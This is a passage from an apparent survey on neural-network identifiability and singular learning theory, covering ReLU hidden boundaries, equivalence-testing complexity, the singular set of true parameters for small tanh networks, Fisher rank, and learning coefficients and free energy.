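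The network is therefore minimal, although one of its boundaries can move without changing the function. Small changes to the weights preserve the sign pattern, the corner and the two different gradient directions, so the same is true throughout an open set of parameters. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of minimal parameters that can vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function. The architectures they consider can also have an open set of identifiable parameters.

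### Identifiable pairs of layers

For polynomial networks, checking consecutive pairs of layers is enough to establish finite identifiability. In ReLU networks, layers can interact over longer distances. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove this by constructing networks with three hidden layers in which an early layer restricts the inputs of a later one. A small example has h₁ = [x₁]₊ and h₂ = [x₂]₊ in its first layer, followed by

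u₁ = [1 − h₁ − 2h₂]₊, u₂ = [1 − 3h₁ − h₂]₊,

v₁ = [5 − u₁ − u₂]₊, v₂ = [5 − 2u₁ − u₂]₊.

The output is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + d. Every unit in the second and third layers has negative incoming weights and a positive bias, so no unit is dead or linear by the sign test, and no layer hides a boundary. If we attach a generic output layer to either the first two hidden layers or the last two, the resulting network passes the test.

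In the full network, however, h₁ and h₂ are never negative, so u₁ and u₂ always lie between 0 and 1, v₁ is at least 3, and v₂ is at least 2. Both third-layer units are therefore linear, and the output bias can absorb a small shift in the bias of v₁. When the last two hidden layers stand alone, their inputs can be negative. At (−5, 0), for example, u₁ = 6 and u₂ = 16, which turns both third-layer units off. The function computed by these two layers alone therefore bends at the units' boundaries, which the full network never reaches.

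### The cost of testing equivalence

A single input with different outputs shows that two networks differ, but showing that they agree on every input can be much harder. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two bottleneck networks with generic parameters compute the same function. It first uses the sign patterns to check whether either network has a hidden boundary. If neither does, it matches the first-layer units up to order and scale, then compares the remaining layers as networks with one hidden layer and nonnegative inputs. If both do and n₂ ≥ 2, it matches the other first-layer units and checks whether a single shift t accounts for all the differences in the biases. For n₂ = 1, it must also identify the reversed units, which it can do from the weights without trying every subset.

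Without the restriction n₁ ≤ d, testing equivalence is coNP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. To show this, Gegenfurtner and colleagues start from a reduction by Froese and colleagues, which turns a graph whose vertices have k colors into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. If the graph contains k vertices of different colors that are all connected to one another, the network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2. Otherwise the maximum is at least 1 lower. For k = 4, it is either 10 or at most 9. Subtracting 9.5 from the output and applying another ReLU then gives a network with two hidden layers that computes zero everywhere exactly when the graph contains no such group. A polynomial-time test for equivalence with the zero network would solve this graph problem, which is NP-hard.

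Equivalence is also coNP-hard for bottleneck networks when non-generic parameters are allowed. An earlier hard construction uses about d² hidden units for d inputs. Adding enough inputs that don't affect the output makes the input layer at least as wide as the first hidden layer, but the resulting weights are not generic.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues expect the remaining case, generic parameters with more first-layer units than inputs, to be hard as well, because the gap between the two possible maxima should remain after small changes to the weights. A proof would need an efficient way to make any network's weights generic. They don't know of one, because generic weights must satisfy none of exponentially many algebraic conditions.

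## The set of optimal parameters and its singular points

When a network of the chosen architecture generates the data, the best parameters are the ones that compute its function, and they usually form a whole equivalence class. For statistical purposes, we also need to know how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from this class; in some directions, it worsens very slowly.

### Zeros of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

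The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's distribution at w is from the true distribution q:

K(w) = E[log q(y | x) − log p(y | x, w)],

where the average runs over inputs and outputs from the true distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two distributions agree. In the Gaussian model, where the output is a true function f₀(x) plus standard noise, it simplifies to

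K(w) = ½ E[(f(x, w) − f₀(x))²].

The set of true parameters is W₀ = {w : K(w) = 0}, which we assume here is not empty. For a tanh network whose inputs fill an interval, W₀ is the equivalence class of any true parameter.

An analytic variety is a set that, near each of its points, consists of the common solutions of finitely many analytic equations. If K is analytic, W₀ is an analytic variety defined by the single equation K = 0. W₀ then has zero volume unless every parameter is optimal, because an analytic function that is zero on an open region is zero everywhere.

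K can fail to be analytic even when the activation function is analytic. The power series of tanh(bx) in the weight b around b = 0 converges only for |b| < π/(2|x|), and this radius shrinks to zero as |x| grows. Watanabe, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, therefore assumes that the radii of convergence have a positive lower bound, which is automatic for bounded data. With normally distributed inputs, the Taylor series of E[tanh²(bx)] at b = 0 diverges for every nonzero b, so K is smooth there but not analytic. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, requires log q − log p to have a power series in w that converges in mean square, but only near the true parameters. This condition also makes K analytic there.

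### Smooth and singular points

A point of a variety is smooth if the variety near it is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue, and singular otherwise. Two crossing lines have a singular point where they meet, and the curve y² = x³ has one at the origin, where it comes to a sharp tip.

The same model can have a smooth W₀ for one true function and a singular W₀ for another. An example is f(x) = abx, a linear network with one hidden unit. If the true function is x, W₀ is the hyperbola ab = 1, which is smooth everywhere. If the true function is zero, W₀ consists of the lines a = 0 and b = 0 and is singular at the origin, where they cross. The Fisher matrix is singular at every point of W₀ in both cases, so a singular Fisher matrix does not imply a singular point of W₀. Watanabe observes that the true-parameter set of a non-identifiable model is in general an analytic set with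 singular points, not a manifold.

### Why ReLU needs separate care

For ReLU networks K may not be analytic even when the inputs are bounded. Consider a single unit max(0, x + c) whose only adjustable weight is its bias, with inputs uniform between −1 and 1 and true function zero. Then

K(c) = 0 for c ≤ −1, and K(c) = (1 + c)³/12 for −1 ≤ c ≤ 1.

The third derivative jumps from 0 to ½ at c = −1. The set W₀ is the half-line c ≤ −1, where the unit is dead. No analytic function of one variable has a half-line as its zero set, so describing W₀ for a ReLU network requires inequalities as well as equations.

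*Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) notes that, for this reason, the standard theory of singular models does not cover ReLU networks. It proves an upper bound on a central quantity of that theory instead of an exact formula. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) divides the input space by which units are active. Within each part, the network's output is a polynomial in the weights.

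Some evidence suggests that the difference matters little in practice. In networks with five hidden units, Murfet and colleagues replaced ReLU with the analytic function x/(1 + e^(−100x)), which closely approximates it. For each of three true functions, their estimates of the learning coefficient λ for the two activations differed by less than 0.004, which was within the standard deviation of the estimates. These were small networks with two inputs, and the agreement does not prove that the theorems hold for ReLU.

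### Two tanh units and a true function of zero

The smallest tanh network whose W₀ has an interesting shape has two hidden units and no biases:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x).

Let the true function be zero. Watanabe used this example in the paper just mentioned, and Washino and Takahashi worked out its set of true parameters with computer algebra in *On the Proof of Lemmata in the Statistical Model*. The set can also be worked out by hand.

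The Taylor series of tanh is z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − …, so near x = 0

f(x) = g₀x − g₁x³/3 + 2g₂x⁵/15 − …, with g_k = a₁b₁^(2k+1) + a₂b₂^(2k+1).

A power series is zero on an interval around 0 only if all its coefficients are zero. The series of tanh has a nonzero coefficient for every odd power, so f is zero exactly when every g_k is zero.

That is an infinite list of polynomial equations in four unknowns. Hilbert's basis theorem guarantees that some finite part of the list has the same solutions, and here the first two equations are enough:

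a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0 and a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ = 0.

The others follow from the recurrence

g_(k+1) = (b₁² + b₂²) g_k − b₁²b₂² g_(k−1),

which we can check by multiplying out. If g₀ and g₁ are zero, the recurrence gives g₂ = 0, then g₃ = 0, and so on. Washino and Takahashi prove that for h units the first h equations are enough, and that a true function with m units of its own requires at most h + m.

To solve the two equations, multiply the first by b₂² and subtract the second. This leaves

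a₁b₁(b₂² − b₁²) = 0.

If a₁ or b₁ is zero, the first equation becomes a₂b₂ = 0, so a₂ or b₂ is zero as well. This gives four planes. If neither a₁ nor b₁ is zero, then b₂ = b₁ or b₂ = −b₁. The first equation gives a₂ = −a₁ when b₂ = b₁, and a₂ = a₁ when b₂ = −b₁. Together with their limit points, where a₁ or b₁ is zero, these solutions form two more planes. W₀ is therefore a union of six planes in four-dimensional space.

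We can label each of the first four planes with one letter per unit, O if the unit's outgoing weight is zero and I if its incoming weight is zero. On the other two planes, the units cancel each other because they are copies or mirror images.

| Plane | Equations | Derivatives of f that are not zero | Fisher rank at typical points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OO | a₁ = a₂ = 0 | tanh(b₁x), tanh(b₂x) | 2 |
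| OI | a₁ = b₂ = 0 | tanh(b₁x), a₂x | 2 |
| IO | b₁ = a₂ = 0 | a₁x, tanh(b₂x) | 2 |
| II | b₁ = b₂ = 0 | a₁x, a₂x | 1 |
| copy | b₁ = b₂, a₁ = −a₂ | tanh(b₁x), a₁x tanh′(b₁x), each twice up to sign | 2 |
| mirror | b₁ = −b₂, a₁ = a₂ | tanh(b₁x), a₁x tanh′(b₁x), each twice up to sign | 2 |

The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of units. Each unit can have a zero outgoing weight, have a zero incoming weight, or belong to a group whose contributions cancel. This gives 24 three-dimensional subspaces for three units and 116 four-dimensional subspaces for four.

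### Where the planes meet

All six planes contain the origin. Both OO and II meet each of OI, IO, copy and mirror in a line. Every other pair of planes, including OO and II, meets only at the origin. In OO, where b₁ and b₂ are free, the four lines are the two coordinate axes and the two diagonals. The same is true in II, where a₁ and a₂ are free.

These eight lines contain all the singular points of W₀. Every point of W₀ outside them lies on only one plane, and W₀ is a smooth surface there.

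The global symmetries of the network permute the planes. Swapping the units exchanges OI and IO and maps each of the other planes to itself. Flipping the signs of one unit's weights exchanges the copy and mirror planes and maps each of the other four to itself. OO and II have the same dimension and meet the other planes in the same pattern, but no symmetry maps one to the other, and the Fisher matrix differs between them.

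### The Fisher rank on each plane

The Fisher matrix of the Gaussian model is E[∇f ∇fᵀ], so its rank is the number of linearly independent functions among the derivatives of f with respect to the weights. The derivative with respect to a_i is tanh(b_i x), and the derivative with respect to b_i is a_i x tanh′(b_i x).

On II, the derivatives with respect to both outgoing weights are zero, since tanh(0) = 0. The derivatives with respect to the incoming weights are a₁x and a₂x, which are both multiples of x, so the rank is 1. At typical points of the other five planes, two of the derivatives are independent, so the rank is 2. The rank falls to 1 on the lines where OO meets other planes. On the line where OO meets OI, for example, the only nonzero derivative is tanh(b₁x). At the origin, all four derivatives are zero, so the matrix is zero.

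The rank also describes how K curves. Murfet and colleagues give the Hessian of K, its matrix of second derivatives, which for one output is

∇²K(w) = E[∇f ∇fᵀ] + E[(f − f₀) ∇²f].

On W₀ the factor f − f₀ is zero, so the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) state the same equality for any model with a negative log-likelihood loss. They also prove that the rank is at most 2λ at each point when the loss is analytic.

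At a smooth point of W₀, every direction along W₀ is a null direction of the matrix, so the rank is at most the codimension of W₀, which is the number of independent directions that lead out of it. Each plane in the example has codimension 2, so a rank of 2 means that K grows quadratically in every direction out of the plane. Murfet and colleagues call a model minimally singular if this happens at every true parameter.

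On II one of the two outward directions has no curvature, although K is positive along it. Start at the point with a₁ and a₂ fixed and both incoming weights zero, and set b₁ = a₂t and b₂ = −a₁t. Then g₀ stays zero, and the first term of the Taylor series that remains is the cubic one:

f(x) ≈ ⅓ a₁a₂(a₁² − a₂²) t³x³.

The output therefore grows as t³ and K as t⁶, so the second derivative of K in this direction is zero.

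Take a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, with inputs uniform between −1 and 1. Raising b₁ alone from 0 to 0.1 increases K from 0 to about 0.0066. Lowering b₂ to −0.2 at the same time reduces K to about 0.0000003, because the linear terms of the two units cancel. This point is not in W₀, but distinguishing its function from the true one would take a very large sample.

The coefficient a₁a₂(a₁² − a₂²) vanishes only if a₁ = 0, a₂ = 0 or a₁ = ±a₂. These equations define the axes and diagonals of II, where II meets the other planes of W₀. At these points, the same movement continues along another of the planes, and K stays exactly zero.

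At the origin, K is flat to second order in all four directions. Watanabe shows that near the origin K lies between two constant multiples of g₀² + g₁², and uses this polynomial to calculate λ = 2/3 there. Kurumadani gives the rank of the Fisher information matrix at a class of singular points in larger networks without biases. Where the redundant units contribute nothing to the rank, the rank is (N + M)H*, where N and M are the numbers of inputs and outputs and H* is the number of hidden units the true function needs. In the example H* is zero, so the rank at the origin is zero.

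### Fukumizu's theorem

Every parameter in the example's W₀ is reducible and has a singular Fisher matrix. Fukumizu's theorem, described earlier, establishes this connection in general for sigmoid and tanh networks with one hidden layer and biases. Fukumizu announced the theorem in 1995 with a proof sketch and published the complete proof in 1996, in *A Regularity Condition of the Information Matrix of a Multilayer Perceptron Network*. Fukumizu and Amari combine this theorem with Sussmann's to conclude that the parameters with a singular Fisher matrix are exactly the reducible ones.

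It is easy to see that a redundant unit makes the derivatives of f linearly dependent. The converse follows from the poles of tanh, by an argument close to the one for Sussmann's theorem. Take an irreducible tanh network with one input and flip signs so that all the incoming weights are positive. Suppose a weighted sum of its derivatives is zero, with real coefficients. The part that belongs to one unit has the form

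α tanh(bx + c) + a(βx + γ) tanh′(bx + c),

where α, β and γ are the coefficients for a, b and c.

Let x₀ be the lowest pole above the real axis of a unit with the largest incoming weight. No other unit has a pole there, so this unit's terms in the sum must stay bounded near x₀. But tanh′ grows like 1/(x − x₀)² there, while tanh grows only like 1/(x − x₀), so the factor βx₀ + γ must be zero. Since β and γ are real and x₀ is not, both are zero. Then α must be zero too, because nothing else can cancel the remaining pole. Repeating the argument for the other units shows that all the coefficients are zero, so the Fisher matrix is invertible. For several inputs, Fukumizu restricts the network to suitable lines in the input space.

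Whether a parameter is reducible depends only on the function it computes, so the theorem leaves two possibilities for W₀. If the true function needs all h hidden units, W₀ consists of 2^h·h! isolated points, and K curves upward in every direction at each of them. If the true function needs fewer, the Fisher matrix is singular at every point of W₀, but removing the redundant units makes it invertible.

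Fukumizu needed the theorem for active learning, where the learner chooses the inputs at which to collect data. The method in the 1995 paper uses the inverse of the Fisher matrix. Fukumizu added a procedure that removes or merges units during training when the expected squared change in the output is below a threshold proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. In a test with one true hidden unit and three in the model, this method had a lower average error over 30 runs than training on randomly drawn inputs.

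The theorem does not imply that every null direction of the Fisher matrix leads to equivalent parameters. A reducible parameter may have additional null directions like the one on II. Such directions also occur when the true function is not zero. For example, if two units are copies with nonzero outgoing weights, moving their incoming weights in opposite directions, in the right proportion, changes the output only to second order.

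### Fixed points of swaps and sign flips

A global symmetry can leave some parameters unchanged. For example, swapping two units has no effect if their corresponding weights are equal. Such fixed points are always reducible in a tanh network with one hidden layer.

To prove this, suppose that a combination of swaps and sign flips, other than the identity, leaves a parameter unchanged. If it moves unit i to the position of another unit j, the weights of the two units must be equal up to a common sign, so one of the units is redundant. If it moves no unit, it must flip the signs of at least one unit's weights. Those weights equal their own negatives, so they are all zero.

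The Fisher matrix is also singular at fixed points, for a reason that does not depend on tanh. Let g be a symmetry that acts linearly on the parameters, and suppose gw = w. Moving from w in a direction v gives the same function as moving equally far in the direction gv, because g maps one path to the other. The output therefore changes at the same rate in both directions, so its derivative in the direction v − gv is zero. For a swap of two hidden units, these directions raise a weight of one unit and lower the corresponding weight of the other. In a network with L inputs and one output, each hidden unit has L + 2 weights, so the matrix has at least L + 2 null directions at a fixed point of a swap.

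Most reducible parameters are not fixed points. The condition a_i = 0 removes one dimension from the parameter space, b_i = 0 removes L, and requiring two units to have equal incoming weights and biases removes L + 1. Requiring a parameter to be fixed by the swap of two units, or by the sign flip of one unit, removes L + 2.

In the six-plane example, the fixed points in W₀ turn out to be exactly the singular points:

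| Symmetry | Its fixed points | Lines of W₀ they contain |
|---|---|---|
| swap | a₁ = a₂, b₁ = b₂ | OO with copy, II with mirror |
| swap and flip both units | a₁ = −a₂, b₁ = −b₂ | OO with mirror, II with copy |
| flip unit 1 | a₁ = b₁ = 0 | OO with IO, II with OI |
| flip unit 2 | a₂ = b₂ = 0 | OO with OI, II with IO |

This coincidence does not hold for other true functions. When the true function is 0.5 + 2 tanh(x + 1), the class described earlier has a crossing where the spare unit has the same incoming weight and bias as the active one but an outgoing weight of zero. No swap or sign flip leaves that parameter unchanged, because the outgoing weights are 2 and 0.

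### Singular points of the space of functions

The network computes the zero function at every point on the six planes, so all six correspond to a single point in the space of functions the architecture can compute. This space can also have singular points of its own.

The space of functions that the two-unit network can compute is singular at the zero function. These functions depend on four weights, and the irreducible ones form a smooth four-dimensional space. At a smooth point, paths through the space can have at most four linearly independent directions. But for every b, the path t·tanh(bx) passes through the zero function at t = 0 in the direction tanh(bx), and different positive values of b give infinitely many linearly independent directions. The same argument applies to every reducible function, because a spare unit can add t·tanh(bx) to it.

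Shahverdi and colleagues prove a result of this kind for deep networks with polynomial activations and no biases. They study subnetworks, in which some hidden units have all their outgoing weights equal to zero. The incoming weights of such a unit can take any value without changing the function, and each choice gives a direction in which the function starts to change when the outgoing weights move away from zero. If these directions span a space of higher dimension than the space of functions, the subnetwork's function is a singular point.

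The theorem requires the activation polynomial to have more nonzero coefficients than the space of functions has dimensions. At least one unit must remain in each hidden layer. Some layer with a missing unit must also follow a layer that has no more remaining units than any layer before it. This last condition holds automatically if the first hidden layer has a missing unit.

Shahverdi and colleagues stress that singular points in this sense and parameters with a singular Fisher matrix are "different and incomparable". A linear network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs illustrates one half of this. It computes exactly the 2 × 2 matrices with determinant zero, which form a three-dimensional cone whose only singular point is the zero matrix. Yet the rescaling symmetry makes the Fisher matrix singular at every parameter, including those that give nonzero matrices.

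Convolutional networks give examples of the opposite case. Suppose each of two layers applies two weights to neighboring positions of its input. With weights (u, 0) in the first layer and (0, v) in the second, the output at position i is v·σ(u·x_(i+1)), because the second layer shifts its input by one position. The weights (0, u) and (v, 0) give the same output, with the shift now in the first layer. Shahverdi and colleagues prove that, for a generic polynomial activation of high degree with σ(0) = 0, the derivatives are linearly independent at every parameter with a nonzero function. The Fisher matrix is then invertible at both parameters, but the space of functions crosses itself at their common function. Apart from the zero function, all singular points of these convolutional networks are self-intersections of this kind.

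The two architectures also differ in training. In a fully connected network with σ(0) = 0, if some units have only zero incoming and outgoing weights, the derivatives of the squared error with respect to those weights are zero. Any critical point of the smaller network without these units is therefore also a critical point of the larger network. Shahverdi and colleagues show that for random targets such subnetworks contain critical points with positive probability. They also show that in the convolutional networks no lower-dimensional algebraic set of parameters has this property, again apart from those that compute zero. They offer this contrast as a geometric explanation of why fully connected networks tend to discard units during training. But they do not determine whether the critical points are minima or saddles, so the theorem does not show that training ends there.

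It is not known whether every singular point of a fully connected network's function space comes from a subnetwork. This is true for linear networks with a hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output, and for a small network with a cubic activation, which Shahverdi and colleagues worked out explicitly.

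## Which redundancies lower the learning coefficient

In Bayesian learning, it matters how much of the parameter space fits almost as well as W₀ does. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the region where K(w) < ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. The region shrinks more slowly when λ is smaller. If the prior density is positive near W₀, its exact shape affects only the constant c.

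In a regular model, K curves upward in all p directions around a single point. The region is then an ellipsoid whose p radii are proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(p/2). This gives λ = p/2 and m = 1.

### From volumes to free energy

The free energy of a model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the observed outputs, averaged over the prior φ:

F_n = −log ∫ ∏ p(y_i | x_i, w) φ(w) dw.

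It is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and a lower value means a better model. Watanabe proved that for a large class of singular models

F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1),

where L_n(w₀) is the average negative log-likelihood of the data at a true parameter. The last term varies with the data but stays bounded as n grows. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) restates the theorem in this form.

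The volume formula explains the middle terms. On average, the log-likelihood of n observations is nK(w) lower at w than at a true parameter, so only parameters with K(w) below about 1/n contribute much to the integral. These parameters have prior mass V(1/n), and −log V(1/n) is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) interprets the same quantity as a description length. In a regular model, n observations justify describing the parameters on a grid with spacing 1/√n. With p = 4 parameters and n = 10,000, a unit cube contains 100⁴ = 10⁸ grid points, so specifying one takes (p/2) log n = log 10⁸ = 18.4 nats. In a singular model, many grid points serve equally well, so a coarser description is enough.

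The learning coefficient λ also determines how well the model predicts new data. If we average predictions over the posterior, their expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution is λ/n to leading order. Murfet and colleagues point out that this holds only for the averaged predictions. The single best-fitting parameter has an error of C/n, where C is generally larger than λ in singular models.

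Restricting V(ε) to a small ball around one point of W₀ gives a local learning coefficient. The λ of a larger region is the smallest local value in it, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes, because the part whose volume shrinks most slowly as ε decreases eventually dominates the total. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) shows that the free-energy expansion also holds for the ball alone, provided no equally good parameter in the ball has a smaller coefficient than the ball's center.

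### Reordering, sign flips and rescaling

Permutations and sign flips do not affect λ. If W₀ consists of N isolated copies of one parameter and the prior density is the same around each, V(ε) is N times the volume around one copy. The exponent stays the same and the free energy is lower by log N, which is 22.0 nats for ten tanh units. This correction matters if we approximate the integral around a single copy, but it does not make the model better, because restricting the prior to a region with one copy of each network would raise the density there by a factor of N and give exactly the same free energy.

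Continuous symmetries lower the exponent λ. Moving along W₀ leaves K at zero, so only the remaining directions must be constrained to within about √ε. If K is quadratic in those directions, λ is half their number. A ReLU unit a·max(0, bx + c) has three parameters and one rescaling symmetry, so λ is 1 instead of 3/2. In general, rescaling lowers λ below p/2 by ½ per hidden unit. At n = 10,000, a penalty of (p/2) log n is therefore too high by 4.6 nats per hidden unit.

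However, if we fix the scale of the ReLU unit by setting b to 1 or −1, two parameters remain and λ is again 1. Rescaling therefore adds a redundant parameter to the count without making the model simpler than one with fixed scales. The same is true of the matrix symmetries of attention. They make 98,304 weights redundant in the 12-head layer discussed earlier, which lowers λ by 49,152 relative to p/2 but leaves it the same as in a layer without the redundant weights.

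A hidden symmetry can lower the learning coefficient λ further than rescaling alone. The deep ReLU network with 15 parameters and four hidden units has λ = 5.5 near a typical identifiable parameter. Where the second layer hides a first-layer boundary, that boundary can move without changing the function, so λ is at most 5. Unlike the reduction from rescaling, this one depends on the true function, and fixing the scales does not remove it.

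### Spare units on the six planes

The earlier network a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) has four parameters, so p/2 = 2. When the true function is zero, W₀ consists of six planes. On four of them, each unit has either zero outgoing weight (labelled O) or zero incoming weight (labelled I). On the other two, copy and mirror, the units cancel each other.

To find λ at a point, we choose local coordinates in which K has a simple form. This is legitimate because, as *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* recalls, analytic changes of coordinates leave λ and m unchanged. Two rules then suffice for this example:

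- If K behaves like a product of powers of the coordinates, such as v²w⁶, each exponent k gives a candidate 1/k. The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it.
- If K behaves like a sum of terms in separate coordinates, the values of λ add up. The multiplicities also add up, minus one for each plus sign. Miki Aoyagi proves this rule in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*.

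At typical points of OO, OI, IO, copy and mirror, K behaves like u² + v² in the two directions, u and v, that lead out of the plane, so λ = ½ + ½ = 1.

On II, where b₁ = b₂ = 0, K is quadratic in one outward direction, u, but, as shown earlier, grows only as the sixth power of the distance in the other, v. The condition u² + v⁶ < ε allows |u| up to about ε^(1/2) and |v| up to about ε^(1/6), so λ = ½ + 1/6 = 2/3. At ε = 0.000001, |v| can reach about 0.1, while |u| can reach only about 0.001.

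Where OO meets another plane, K instead behaves like u² + v²w², because the planes cross where v and w are both zero. In the second term, v and w give equal candidates, so λ is still 1 but m rises to 2. This adds a logarithmic factor to the volume but does not change the exponent. For example, in a unit square, the region where v < 0.001 has area 0.001, while the region where vw < 0.001 has area 0.001 × (1 + log 1000) ≈ 0.0079.

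| Position in W₀ | K behaves like | λ | m | λ log n − (m − 1) log log n at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typical points of five planes | u² + v² | 1 | 1 | 9.2 nats |
| OO meets OI, IO, copy or mirror | u² + v²w² | 1 | 2 | 7.0 nats |
| typical points of II | u² + v⁶ | 2/3 | 1 | 6.1 nats |
| II meets OI, IO, copy or mirror | u² + v²w⁶ | 2/3 | 1 | 6.1 nats |
| the origin | between multiples of g₀² + g₁² | 2/3 | 1 | 6.1 nats |

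A regular model with four parameters would have 18.4 nats in the last column. The coefficient for the whole model is 2/3, the smallest value in the table.

In this example, λ is therefore lower because K vanishes faster than quadratically, not because W₀ has singular points. It is already 2/3 at the smooth points of II, and it is 1 at the crossings on OO. The Fisher matrix can show that a direction is flat to second order, but it does not distinguish K = v⁴ from K = v⁶, or either from K = 0.

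The neighborhood of II contributes to the free-energy integral in proportion to n^(−2/3), and the neighborhood of a typical point on another plane contributes in proportion to n^(−1). At n = 10,000, the ratio is n^(1/3) ≈ 21.5, or 3.1 nats. The multiplicity of the crossings on OO offsets 2.2 of these nats. With differences this small, the constants left out of the expansion can matter as much as λ.

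### One true unit and one spare

Now let the true function be 2 tanh(x) and keep the same two-unit model. The active unit has a₁ = 2 and b₁ = 1. If the spare unit has a₂ = 0 and a typical value of b₂, K is quadratic in a₁, b₁ and a₂, and b₂ is free, so λ = 3/2. If b₂ = 0 as well, a₂ and b₂ affect the output only through terms that contain their product, so λ is still 3/2 but m = 2.

A duplicated unit has b₁ = b₂ = 1 and a₁ + a₂ = 2. Changing the total outgoing weight increases K quadratically, and so does changing the weighted average of b₁ and b₂. But suppose the incoming weights change by Δ₁ and Δ₂ with a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂ = 0. The first-order changes cancel and the output changes by about

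½(a₁Δ₁² + a₂Δ₂²) x² tanh″(x).

K therefore grows as the fourth power of the distance in this direction. The remaining direction, which shifts outgoing weight from one unit to the other, does not change K. Thus λ = ½ + ½ + ¼ = 5/4, the smallest value in W₀.

| State of the second unit | λ | m | λ log n − (m − 1) log log n at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one zero weight, the other typical | 3/2 | 1 | 13.8 nats |
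| both weights zero | 3/2 | 2 | 11.6 nats |
| duplicate of the active unit | 5/4 | 1 | 11.5 nats |

At 10,000 observations, a duplicate unit has 10 times the posterior mass of a typical spare unit with zero outgoing weight, before constants, which is an advantage of 2.3 nats. Its advantage over a spare unit near zero in both weights is only 0.1 nats, because n^(1/4) is 10 and log n is 9.2. With enough data the duplicate has more posterior mass than either, since n^(1/4) grows faster than log n.

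A model with a single unit has λ = 1 for the same true function. The spare unit adds two parameters, which would add 1 to λ in a regular model but add only ¼ here. Redundant units therefore raise λ, but by less than half the number of parameters they add.

### Kurumadani's shopping rule

Finding suitable coordinates by hand soon becomes impractical. Kurumadani gives an upper bound on the local λ and explains it as a shopping trip. For a parameter whose spare units have zero incoming and outgoing weights,

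2λ ≤ (rank of the Fisher matrix) + (number of items bought).

The calculation counts terms from the Taylor series of the activation function at 0. Their degrees are the powers with nonzero coefficients, which are 1, 3, 5 and so on for tanh. With one input and one output, there is one term of each degree. With several inputs or outputs, there is one for each combination of an output and a monomial of that degree in the inputs. The count starts with the lowest degrees and stops when the degrees add up to the number of incoming weights on the spare units, or when the number of terms reaches the number of those units' outgoing weights, whichever comes first. The last term may count as a fraction if its full degree would exceed the first limit.

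For two spare tanh units and the zero function, the rank is 0 and the budget and demand are both 2. The budget covers all of the item of size 1, and the remaining 1 covers a third of the item of size 3. The total is 4/3, so λ ≤ 2/3.

If the true function has one unit and the spare unit's weights are zero, the rank is 2 and the spare unit's leading effect is first order in its incoming weight. This effect adds 1 to the bound, so 2λ ≤ 3. For a duplicate whose outgoing weight is zero, the rank is also 2, but a small change in the active unit's incoming weight can cancel the first-order effect. The leading effect is then second order in the difference between the two incoming weights and adds only 1/2, so 2λ ≤ 2.5.

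This order reverses when there are more spare units. For tanh with one input and one output, nine spare units form groups of 1, 3 and 5 if they are all zero, or groups of 2, 3 and 4 if they are duplicates. Each full group adds 1 to the total, so both totals are 3. A tenth unit fills 1/7 of the next group for zeros and 1/5 for duplicates. The totals are then 3 1/7 and 3 1/5, so zeros give the smaller bound.

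When the true function is zero and the network has h tanh units, the first k items cost 1 + 3 + … + (2k − 1) = k², so a budget of h buys about √h of them. λ is therefore about √h/2, whereas p/2 = h. The exact value, which Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes from earlier work by Aoyagi, is

λ = (h + k² + k)/(4k + 2), where k is √h rounded down.

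For h = 2 this is again 2/3. For h = 128 it is 5.65, compared with p/2 = 128.

The rule reflects a trade-off in volume. Suppose all the incoming weights of the spare units have size about t. As t shrinks, the volume available to these weights shrinks in proportion to t raised to the number of them. But the combination of outgoing weights that multiplies x^k then only needs to be smaller than about √ε/t^k, instead of √ε. The choice of t that leaves the most volume gives the same exponent as the rule. Watanabe derives a similar bound by restricting the incoming weights to a shrinking ball.

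This calculation gives only an upper bound on λ, because it covers one kind of region and others may contain more volume. Kurumadani proves that the bound is exact if the combinations of outgoing weights are independent for every nonzero choice of the spare incoming weights. Both one-unit cases meet this condition, but the two-unit case with zero truth does not, since the combinations coincide when b₁ = b₂. The exact formula for h = 2 still gives the same value, 2/3. With one input, the smaller of the bounds for zero and duplicated spare units agrees with the known learning coefficient of tanh networks.

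With several inputs, the bound can be higher than the exact learning coefficient. For a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, where the true function is zero, the bound is λ ≤ 2 but the exact value is 3/2. The exact value comes from a larger region of parameters than the one behind the bound. In this region, the incoming matrix is within √ε of a matrix of rank one, which is one condition, and the outgoing matrix nearly vanishes on the image of that rank-one matrix, which is two more. Each condition holds to within about √ε and contributes 1/2 to λ, for a total of 3/2. When all three widths are d, the bound is d²/2, while the exact value is 3d²/8 for even d.

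### Exact values for linear and ReLU networks

Aoyagi's results give λ exactly for linear networks of any depth. For a network that multiplies its input by L matrices of size 10 × 10, without biases, the formula gives:

| Matrices L | p/2 | λ if the true product is invertible | λ if the true product is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 250 | 50 | 30 |

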